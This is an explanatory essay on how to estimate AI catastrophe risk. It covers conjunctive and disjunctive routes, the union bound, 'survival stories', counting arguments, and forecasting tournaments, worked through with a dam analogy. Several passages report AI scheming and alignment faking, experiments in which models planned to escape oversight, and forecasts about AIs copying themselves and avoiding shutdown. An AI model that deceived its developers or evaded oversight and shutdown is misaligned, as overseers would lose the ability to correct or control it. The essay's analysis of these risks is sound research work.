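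The word "fallacy" fits the three habits but not the method of multiplying conditional probabilities. That method is valid, and it gives the right answer whenever the figures are right and the list is complete. The argument from fallacy, by contrast, is a wrong inference whatever its premises. As Carlsmith points out, some things need many conditions to hold, and reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide that.

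Someone who calls an estimate a multiple-stage fallacy therefore has to find the mistake. Harms does this by showing that the blogger counts the same hopes at several stages. A resident who makes this charge against the town's 10 percent has to name a step whose probability is too low, or a route that the engineer's three steps and the fallback probability don't cover. For example, if he knew that eight out of ten dams with weak foundations collapse in a severe flood, the last step would be 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the engineer's route would have a probability of 16 percent.

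## How the number of routes to disaster bears on the chance of avoiding it

One missing step is enough to stop a chain of events from ending in disaster. But several chains may lead to the same disaster, and avoiding it means avoiding all of them. For this reason, people who expect a catastrophe from AI often call it disjunctive, meaning that it happens if at least one of several things happens. Sceptics answer that it is conjunctive, meaning that it happens only if several things all happen.

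Suppose an inspector lists ten ways that a dam could fail, and gives each a 5 percent chance. The dam stands only if none of them happens, and the chance of that depends on how often they happen together. If the ten are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance of failure is about 40 percent. If no two can happen together, the chance of failure is the sum of their probabilities, 50 percent. If they always happen together, perhaps because one earthquake would cause all ten, the chance of failure is only 5 percent.

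| Routes | Always together | Independent | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| Ten at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| One at 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

For any list of routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The disaster is at least as likely as its most likely route, which gives the lower bound on its probability. The upper bound, which mathematicians call the union bound, is the sum of the routes' probabilities. The sum counts a case twice if two routes happen in it, so it may be too high but is never too low. If the sum is above 1, the bound is uninformative. Adams's limit on the uncertainty of a conclusion is the same inequality, where each route is one of the premises being false.

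We can therefore learn little about the risk from the number of routes without knowing their probabilities and how much they overlap. Ten routes at 1 percent each are less dangerous than one at 30 percent, however much they overlap. The number also depends on how finely someone divides the routes. The first town gave its dam a 0.02 chance of failing if the engineer's steps don't all hold. A resident could split that into twenty separate ways to fail, each with a chance of 0.001, without making the dam any more likely to fail.

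One way to get an exact total is to count each route only in the cases where no earlier route on the list has happened, as the town did when it added 0.10 and 0.90 × 0.02. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly all humans into five categories: deaths nobody intended, and deaths intended by a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Each event goes into the first category that fits it, so the categories don't overlap and their probabilities add up to the whole risk. They point out that humanity has to prevent all five to survive, and rightly call this a tautology, since it would be just as true if the five together had a probability of one in a million.

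### Closing one route

Overlap also determines how much the inspector's town gains by closing a route. If the ten routes are exclusive, closing one lowers the risk from 50 to 45 percent. If they are independent, it lowers the risk from 40 to 37 percent. If one earthquake would cause all ten, closing one doesn't lower the risk, because the other nine would still bring down the dam, but bracing the whole structure against earthquakes could remove all of it.

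Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a similar warning about AI. Their routes include misaligned systems, deliberate misuse, failures within organisations and reckless competition. In each route, something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it and humanity can't recover. Blocking an essential step makes that route less likely, but they say that judging the overall risk also requires looking at the other routes and at weaknesses the routes share.

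Closing one route to disaster can make another more likely. The blog post *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful AI models to governments and trusted companies. This might keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them, but it would also concentrate power, which is itself dangerous.

### One event, described both ways

A disaster can be both disjunctive and conjunctive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows this in a single formula. Let p₁ be the chance that people develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy fundamentally, and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. Let p₃ be the chance that an AI that takes over is not aligned with human interests, and p₄ the chance that an aligned one still can't be corrected. Then

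p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

There are two routes to disaster, and each needs several things to happen. If the four probabilities were 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the routes would have probabilities of 12 percent and 5.6 percent, for a total of 17.6 percent. That total is the same whether one stresses how many steps each route needs, as a sceptic might, or that either route is enough, as a pessimist might.

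The town's dam is similar. It survives the engineer's route if any one of her three steps doesn't happen, but it has to survive every other route too. A resident who knew only this structure would have almost no idea of the risk. If there are ten independent routes of three steps each, the chance of disaster is 74 percent when every step has a probability of 0.5, and 8 percent when every step has a probability of 0.2.

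Sometimes only one step is disjunctive. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute where Harms works, argues that AI capable of science and engineering would quickly outperform people. It lists advantages such as speed and mathematical ability, and says that many of them would be sufficient alone. That is a good reason to give this step a high probability, but it has no bearing on whether such an AI would do any harm. If a route had three steps, each with a probability of 0.5, and this argument raised one of them to 0.95, the probability of the whole route would rise from 12.5 percent to about 24 percent.

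### Soares's case, and doubts about it

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) says he thinks survival is a narrow target, in reply to people who thought he saw ruin that way. In his view, survival requires that someone find a way to deploy AGI that prevents others from destroying the world with it, that researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, and that the organisations involved be run well enough to carry this through. Because failing at any of these is enough for ruin, he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent, not counting deliberate misuse.

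If the three conditions for survival are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being met, humanity has a 12.5 percent chance of surviving. If each has an 80 percent chance, humanity's chance is about 51 percent. For the risk to exceed 90 percent with three independent and equally likely conditions, each must have a chance below about 46 percent. The argument that failing any one condition is enough for ruin doesn't establish that figure, so anyone who claims a risk that high has to defend it separately.

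The conditions may also share a cause, such as humanity's general competence, which Soares warns against overestimating. A competent world would be more likely to meet all three. With the neglected dam's figures, each condition has a 90 percent chance of being met in a competent world and a 10 percent chance in an equally likely incompetent one. Humanity then survives with probability 0.365, compared with 0.125 if the conditions were independent, so here the shared cause makes survival more likely.

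One commenter objected that although any one of several failures would lead to disaster in the model, the model itself might not apply. Progress in AI could stall for decades, regulation could cripple research, or alignment could turn out to be easy. The commenter compared Soares's list to a list of ways a perpetual motion machine might break down. Such a list would make the machine look unlikely to work, but the real reason to be sure it won't is that the laws of physics rule it out, and nothing comparable rules out survival.

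Another commenter replied that a long stall had less than a 5 percent chance, and that effective regulation and easy alignment each had less than a 10 percent chance. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the three would prevent disaster is below 25 percent. This fits the commenter's view that the objection defeats the claim that the risk is above 95 percent, but not the claim that it is above 50 percent. However, a fourth way to avoid disaster that neither commenter had thought of would raise the chance of survival.

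The forecaster Nuño Sempere doubts that AI catastrophe is mainly a matter of many routes, any one of which would be enough. When Carlsmith divided the argument into a few steps and got a low estimate, many people in Sempere's circle concluded that the method was biased. Sempere points out that the estimate could also be low because the catastrophe requires several things to happen. For example, AI causing a great disaster and that disaster killing everyone are two separate steps. He gives some weight to both explanations but leans towards the second. He puts the chance of doom at about 10 percent.

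He also found it odd that people who argue for a high risk say every newcomer has a different reason for doubt and that they can answer each one. If each answer is only fairly convincing, the doubts may be strong together even though each looks weak on its own, because survival, like disaster, can come about in any of several ways. If there were ten independent reasons for safety, each with a 10 percent chance of being right and each sufficient, the chance of safety would be 65 percent.

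### Making a risk look large with a list

A writer on LessWrong has described the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a person lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the chance of each, and ends up with a very high total. If ten independent routes really have a 1 percent chance each, the total risk is 9.6 percent. Someone who assigns each route 5 percent because that sounds modest will get a total of 40 percent.

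Readers replied that the two errors are the same, since an argument that a disaster is disjunctive (any of several routes leads to it) is also an argument that avoiding it is conjunctive (every route must be blocked). If Soares gives each condition for survival too low a probability, he makes survival look improbable, as Silver did with Trump's nomination. The writer observed that people seldom make this error with explicit numbers. More often, they say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a high total probability, which is harder to check because a critic can't point to a figure that is too high.

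### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list ways for humanity to survive AI instead of ways for AI to destroy it. They consider the next few thousand years, and they count a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction. They describe four "survival stories":

- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
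- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, such AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that means to destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the stories' conditional chances of failure, as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the conditional chances of his five stages. They do this for several imaginary people, and the table shows each person's estimate of each story's chance of success.

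| Story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Fan of alignment | Fan of a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates for a single story differ only by a factor of nine. A sixth person gives each story between 5 and 25 percent, which makes the risk somewhere from 32 to 81 percent. (The paper has 24 for the lower figure, apparently a slip.)

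Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "for example at least 5%". They think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable because every story faces a serious obstacle. AI is improving fast, countries and companies are in a race that none can leave on its own, and powerful AI systems would probably compete with people for resources. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, and each year is another route to disaster. If oversight had a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, it would fail at some point in 3,000 years with probability 0.95.

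They also argue that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, then keeping the risk below 5 percent requires alignment and oversight together to have at least a 75 percent chance of working. At those limits, the chance that both pairs fail is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

This method is open to the multiple-stage fallacy. If the moderate optimist split his four safeguards into eight and again gave each a 50 percent chance of working, his estimate of the risk would fall from 6.25 percent to about 0.4 percent.

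The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is also correct only if he has allowed for links between the stories. A reader might think the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. He would then give each story, taken alone, a 50 percent chance of success, as the moderate optimist does. But his chance of destruction would be the average of their estimates, 0.01 and 65.6 percent, which is 32.8 percent. Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges to the four stories are structurally independent, but they also say that conflict between people and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder.

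Another link works in the opposite direction, because better oversight can make a ban less likely. In a scenario they describe, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Without that disaster, nobody is alarmed enough to ban the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They recommend being ready to press for a ban after an accident, but they don't recommend letting accidents happen.

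Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no information should put the risk higher than it first appears. This could happen, for instance, if she treats five outcomes as equally likely, one for each of the four stories that might save humanity and one for destruction, which puts the risk at 20 percent. Giving each safeguard separately an even chance of failing puts it at 6.25 percent. As with any even split, the answer depends on how someone frames the question. Grossi also thinks that two kinds of ignorance affect any such estimate: not knowing what our options would lead to, and not knowing all the states the world could be in.

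### What the critics said

The most important criticism for the arithmetic, from Dung's *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), is that the four survival stories may not be the only ones. For example, a world with many superhuman AI systems might be safe because each stops the others from seizing control, even if none is aligned and people supervise none of them. Omitting a survival story makes the estimated risk too high. Someone who lists stories of destruction instead will estimate the risk too low if they miss one.

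Dung therefore recommends using both lists. The survival stories give an upper bound on the risk, and the destruction stories give a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, she has made a mistake. This is a useful check, but the results are bounds only if the probabilities used to calculate them are right. Someone who lists every survival story but is too hopeful about alignment will still get an "upper bound" below the true risk.

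Dung also thinks it doesn't help to add a fifth story called "something else saves us". This would complete the list, but nobody can estimate the chance of "something else" without an idea of what it might be.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their estimate of the risk is strictly an upper bound, and were happy to add a world of many AI systems as a fifth story, but they doubted that the estimate was much too high. In their analogy, a host estimates the chance that a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The host might have missed a reason, but it would be strange if the friend stayed away for one that wasn't on the list.

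They were less sure that having many AI systems would make the world safer. If aligned and unaligned systems bargained over resources, humanity might survive on the share that went to the aligned ones. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, the unaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily anyway, or alignment might make the aligned ones weaker.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes the probability of one route to disaster. Nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but we don't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Svarc wants a concrete mechanism that leads from conflict to destruction. He also examines the examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal. In one, a model asked the user an unnecessary question before doing a sum, which is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

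In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they meant their arguments to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail. States deter each other because they are roughly comparable in power, and people may be unable to deter a far stronger AI. The reply also cites newer experiments in which advanced models planned to escape oversight or pretended to accept values they didn't hold. These experiments are better evidence than the unnecessary question, but they show only that models can hide goals, which doesn't answer Svarc's question of why such goals would lead to humanity's destruction.

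Two other critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that mass unemployment from automation could lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues replied that anger over lost jobs has usually delayed machines without stopping them permanently, and that unrest in one country puts little pressure on the government of another.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, praises the approach for first assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what could prevent this. She thinks this divides up the possibilities better and so gives better-justified probabilities. The approach does make optimists say what they are counting on. But listing ways to survive is no more neutral than listing ways to die, as psychologists have found in experiments on simpler topics.

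### How a list changes an estimate

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Describing an event in more detail, which they call unpacking, usually makes it seem more probable. In one experiment, students estimated a 58 percent chance that a death is from natural causes, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent. They estimated 32 percent for unnatural causes, but their estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent.

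About 92 percent of deaths were actually from natural causes, so unpacking brought the first estimate closer to the truth and moved the second further from it. A longer list can correct an estimate that left things out, or inflate one that was already too high.

People might raise their estimates because they take a detailed question as a hint. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples had as many children as the last digit of that person's phone number. The digit was arbitrary, so it couldn't be taken as a hint, but the average answers for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

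They also found that people judge an event less probable when the alternative to it is broken down into specific possibilities. So a reader who goes through five detailed ways AI could kill everyone will tend to estimate a higher risk than one who goes through four detailed ways humanity could survive, even if both know the same facts.

The effect isn't universal. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the parts sometimes added up to more than the whole and sometimes to less. In 2004 the psychologist Sloman, who also studied the weak evidence effect, found with several co-workers that naming atypical examples can lower an estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease. An advocate who lists several far-fetched routes to a catastrophe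 may therefore make it seem less likely, though adding a route can never lower its actual probability.

Missing items may be a bigger problem than detailed ones. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. It had branches for the battery, the starter, the fuel, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how often each was to blame, and attributed 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group got a tree without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent.

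Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. In the party analogy, the host may feel certain that he has thought of nearly every reason his friend could stay away, but people looking at half a fault tree also felt that it was nearly complete. Few people know as much about surviving superhuman AI as a mechanic knows about cars. Cappelen and colleagues may still be right that their four stories cover most of the possibilities, but their confidence is weak evidence of it. A pessimist's confidence that he has considered every way out is weak evidence too.

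Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a further explanation in 2005, when they found that people start by dividing probability equally among the categories in front of them and then adjust too little. Someone filling in a form with one box for "the dam fails" and one for "the dam stands" starts from a one in two chance of failure. If the form has ten boxes for different failures and one for "the dam stands", she starts from ten in eleven. People who knew more about the subject were less affected, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias.

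A resident can check his estimate by filling in both forms. If he answers 12 percent on the short form and 40 percent on the long one, he should look for the routes that make up the difference. He may have forgotten a serious route the first time, or he may have given 3 percent each to several routes that should have been near zero.

### Counting possible outcomes

Some arguments treat the number of ways an outcome could happen as a guide to its probability. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on LessWrong, describes the general form, in which a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably give an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. In the AI version, superintelligent systems could have a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction are compatible with human survival.

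Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a version of the counting argument that Carlsmith discussed in a later report. It concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, since nearly every goal gives it a reason to behave well until it can escape, while an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign motives. More schemers than non-schemers are therefore possible, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

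The conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each possibility, which is the principle of indifference again. Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning implies neural networks will never work. For any set of training examples, far more functions fit those examples and give nonsense on new ones than fit both. If each function were equally likely, a trained network would almost always memorise its examples and fail on everything else. In practice, networks often do well on new examples, so training doesn't choose among functions at random.

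Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to creationist arguments that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance, such as the one based on Hoyle's calculation. Similarly, far more arrangements of rock and concrete would leak than would hold water, but most dams hold water because engineers don't arrange the materials at random.

One reader agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak but replied that Carlsmith had relied on a looser one, in which scheming deserves serious attention because training could lead to it in many ways. This version doesn't assume that all the possibilities are equally likely. The reader thought it was better but still weak, because the same reasoning would also have led us to expect networks to fail on new examples. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said that the theoretical arguments about scheming had received far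 too little of it.

Another reader defended the prediction about networks. People worked hard to find methods that generalise well, so the success of those methods doesn't show that it was unreasonable to expect failure beforehand. Nobody has yet found a method that reliably prevents scheming. This is a fair warning against relying on luck, but the reader concedes that the outcome depends on the method rather than the number of ways to fail.

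Experiments on a simple video game give some idea of which goals training produces. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right and ignored it. It had learned the wrong goal, so we can't assume that training instils the right one. But the goal it learned was the obvious alternative, not one drawn at random from a vast space. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

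Soares describes most of the space of outcomes as full of ruin. If he is counting bad outcomes, this doesn't support his 90 percent estimate. If he means that the bad outcomes together have most of the probability, he is restating his conclusion and still needs his three conditions to support it.

The objection to counting removes a reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. To show that, Belrose and Pope need further evidence, such as tests in which models have a chance to scheme and consistently don't. Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which some models did plan to escape oversight, and these count against Belrose and Pope whether or not anyone can say how many possible schemers there are.

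## Settling the dispute by shared questions, scored forecasts and bets

Two people who disagree about the risk of a catastrophe may still agree on what would show which of them is right. They first define the outcome and give it a date. Then they look for a crux, a question whose answer would substantially change at least one person's estimate, preferably one that can be answered within a few years. Each writes down how likely he thinks each answer is, and how likely he would think the catastrophe was if that answer turned out to be true. Once they know the answer, they score their forecasts or settle a bet.

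Suppose the engineer accepts the town's figures for the main dam and puts its chance of failing within 20 years at 11.8 percent. The resident who knows about the water main says 5.9 percent. They disagree only about the seepage, so they hire a driller to find out whether there is any. Another resident accepts the engineer's three steps but believes that the dam stands on an earthquake fault, so he uses a fallback probability of 0.2 and gets 28 percent.

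| | Engineer | Resident who knows about the water main | Resident who believes in the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drilling | 11.8% | 5.9% | 28.0% |
| The driller finds seepage | 21.6% | 21.6% | 36.0% |
| The driller finds none | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |

The drilling settles the argument about the water main, whatever the driller finds, but it does much less to settle the argument about the fault. The engineer and the last resident are 16.2 points apart before the drilling and either 14.4 or 18 points apart afterwards. Each result has a 0.5 chance, so the expected gap is still 16.2 points. Both would learn a lot about the dam from the drilling, but they need a geologist to settle their dispute.

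### What the two sides of the AI dispute disagree about

A crux can settle a dispute only if the disagreement is about something that evidence could show. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between 2018 and 2026 about the risks of AI. They used language models to divide each argument into premises and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by other speakers and picked out the premises that contradicted each other. Some contradictions would disappear if the speakers settled another one, and the rest are the root disagreements.

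The table gives the results for existential risk. Definitions make up the remainder of each column.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

One of the pairs is the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks that people exaggerate the danger, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control superintelligent AI indefinitely. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he expects good AI systems to block attacks by bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and says that there would be no second chance after an existential disaster.

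In disputes about AI companions, by contrast, three-quarters of the opposed pairs didn't contradict each other. The rest seemed to disagree more about values and about what counts as real human connection, but the sample was too small to be sure.

These percentages depend on how the language models read the transcripts. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Podcast guests are also an unrepresentative sample of people with opinions about AI. But if the main disagreements are about causes and forecasts, evidence could in principle settle them. Forecasts are easier to test than causal claims, because a causal claim about superhuman AI may be untestable until such AI exists.

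### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people took part, some superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, they deliberated in four stages. The organisers also rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments.

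By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. Neither group had persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so it is harder to attribute their disagreement about extinction to different expectations of progress.

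Some readers thought the test was unfair. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really come across arguments about AI extinction before, and probably couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others complained that the tournament had too few machine learning experts.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The institute answered these complaints with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents agree on what evidence would change each one's view. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew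 the subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had said.

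Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When a survey asked each group for the other side's best arguments, the answers closely matched what that side said itself. (A person can summarise an argument well without feeling its force, so this isn't conclusive.)

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030, and gave most of them about ten minutes' thought each. One of the strongest asks whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table gives each group's medians.

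| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe if the answer is yes | 1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe if the answer is no | 0.10% | 22.8% |

A yes would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten. It would hardly change the worried group's estimate, perhaps because they expect AI to gain such abilities eventually. A no would not change the sceptics' estimate, since they expect that answer, and would lower the worried group's by about two points. The gap between the groups starts at 24.9 points and would shrink to 24 after a yes or 22.7 after a no. The ratio of their estimates would shrink much more after a yes, from 250 to 1 to 25 to 1.

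The four figures in a column needn't fit together exactly, because these medians come from different people and the researchers calculated the last row from the participants' other answers. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

A sceptic's estimate can rise a great deal only if something he thinks unlikely happens. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance, for example, can't also give himself more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because his present estimate would then have to be above 10 percent of 1 percent, which is 0.1 percent.

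Many of the questions mattered to only one group. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the worried group's median would fall from 25 percent to 6 percent, but the sceptics' wouldn't change. The best question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. Each group would be most impressed if people it already trusted changed their minds. Such questions may predict changes of opinion well, but they don't identify the evidence that would justify a change.

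Other questions turned out not to matter, including some that people often argue about. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4 percent a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

The researchers measured a question's usefulness by comparing what a person would learn from its answer with what they would learn from an oracle who knew whether the catastrophe would happen. For the median participant, the best question was 5 percent as useful as the oracle in the worried group and 10 percent as useful in the sceptical group. For example, if someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, a question about 5 percent as useful as the oracle might have a 20 percent chance of a yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. A no would raise it to 29.7 percent.

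The two sides disagreed much less when the forecast covered a longer period. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of people before 2100, the medians were 1 and 32 percent. The groups were far apart on that question even though it allowed for survivors, so the longer period probably does more than the broader set of outcomes to explain why their forecasts were closer. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045. Two people who argue about "the risk from AI" without giving a date may disagree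 mostly about timing.

A question with a date can still be unclear. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study asked what would count as an AI avoiding shutdown. The criteria seemed to cover both starting a new copy of itself when someone deactivates another and the much harder task of breaking into secure private computers and running there. The researchers add that when a sceptic imagines the answer being yes, he may picture a system that barely meets the criteria, while a worried participant pictures one that resists a government.

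### Finding more informative questions

The institute also asked experts what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. Each event had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, in some cases only if an earlier event on the list had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and gives the probability of extinction on every branch.

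The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would affect their estimates. They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular questions about AI from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times more informative.

The most informative question, about AI causing many deaths by 2050 without an effective response, was 6.3 percent as informative as an oracle. The best question from the websites was 0.28 percent as informative. Nobody had written the website questions for this purpose, so they were easy to beat, and there were only eight forecasters. The method also takes a lot of work. Still, the comparison shows that the questions people most like to forecast may have little to do with what they are arguing about.

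The superforecasters mostly valued questions about AI doing actual harm. The experts valued these too, but gave more weight than the superforecasters did to whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. Because the experts were also much more worried, the study doesn't show whether this difference comes from their expertise or their worry.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

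| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2026 the institute similarly said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress in AI.

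The experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress do not show that they were also right to be more worried. The same experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about green technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts expected faster change in general, which helped them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule of always predicting no change, though the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

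The institute also checked whether the more accurate people gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, the institute could have missed a modest relationship, but these results give no reason to trust one side's estimate of extinction risk over the other's.

A more basic problem is that these questions test only how fast AI improves. Someone who thinks that catastrophe requires powerful AI can write its probability as

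P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. Dividing their final risk estimates by these figures gives a last term of roughly 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the worried group. If a run of surprising benchmark results convinced the median sceptic that powerful AI was certain, his risk estimate would rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent.

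That understates the effect of fast progress, because several sceptics thought that 2100 was too soon for anything so dangerous. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2090, it has sixty more years in which it could cause a disaster before 2100. But the sceptics' forecasts suggest that even fast progress wouldn't change their estimates much. Their median estimate was 0.12 percent if AI solved new mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10 percent if it didn't. When superforecasters assessed Carlsmith's premises, they were also more confident than he was that the technology would arrive, but still gave a lower overall probability.

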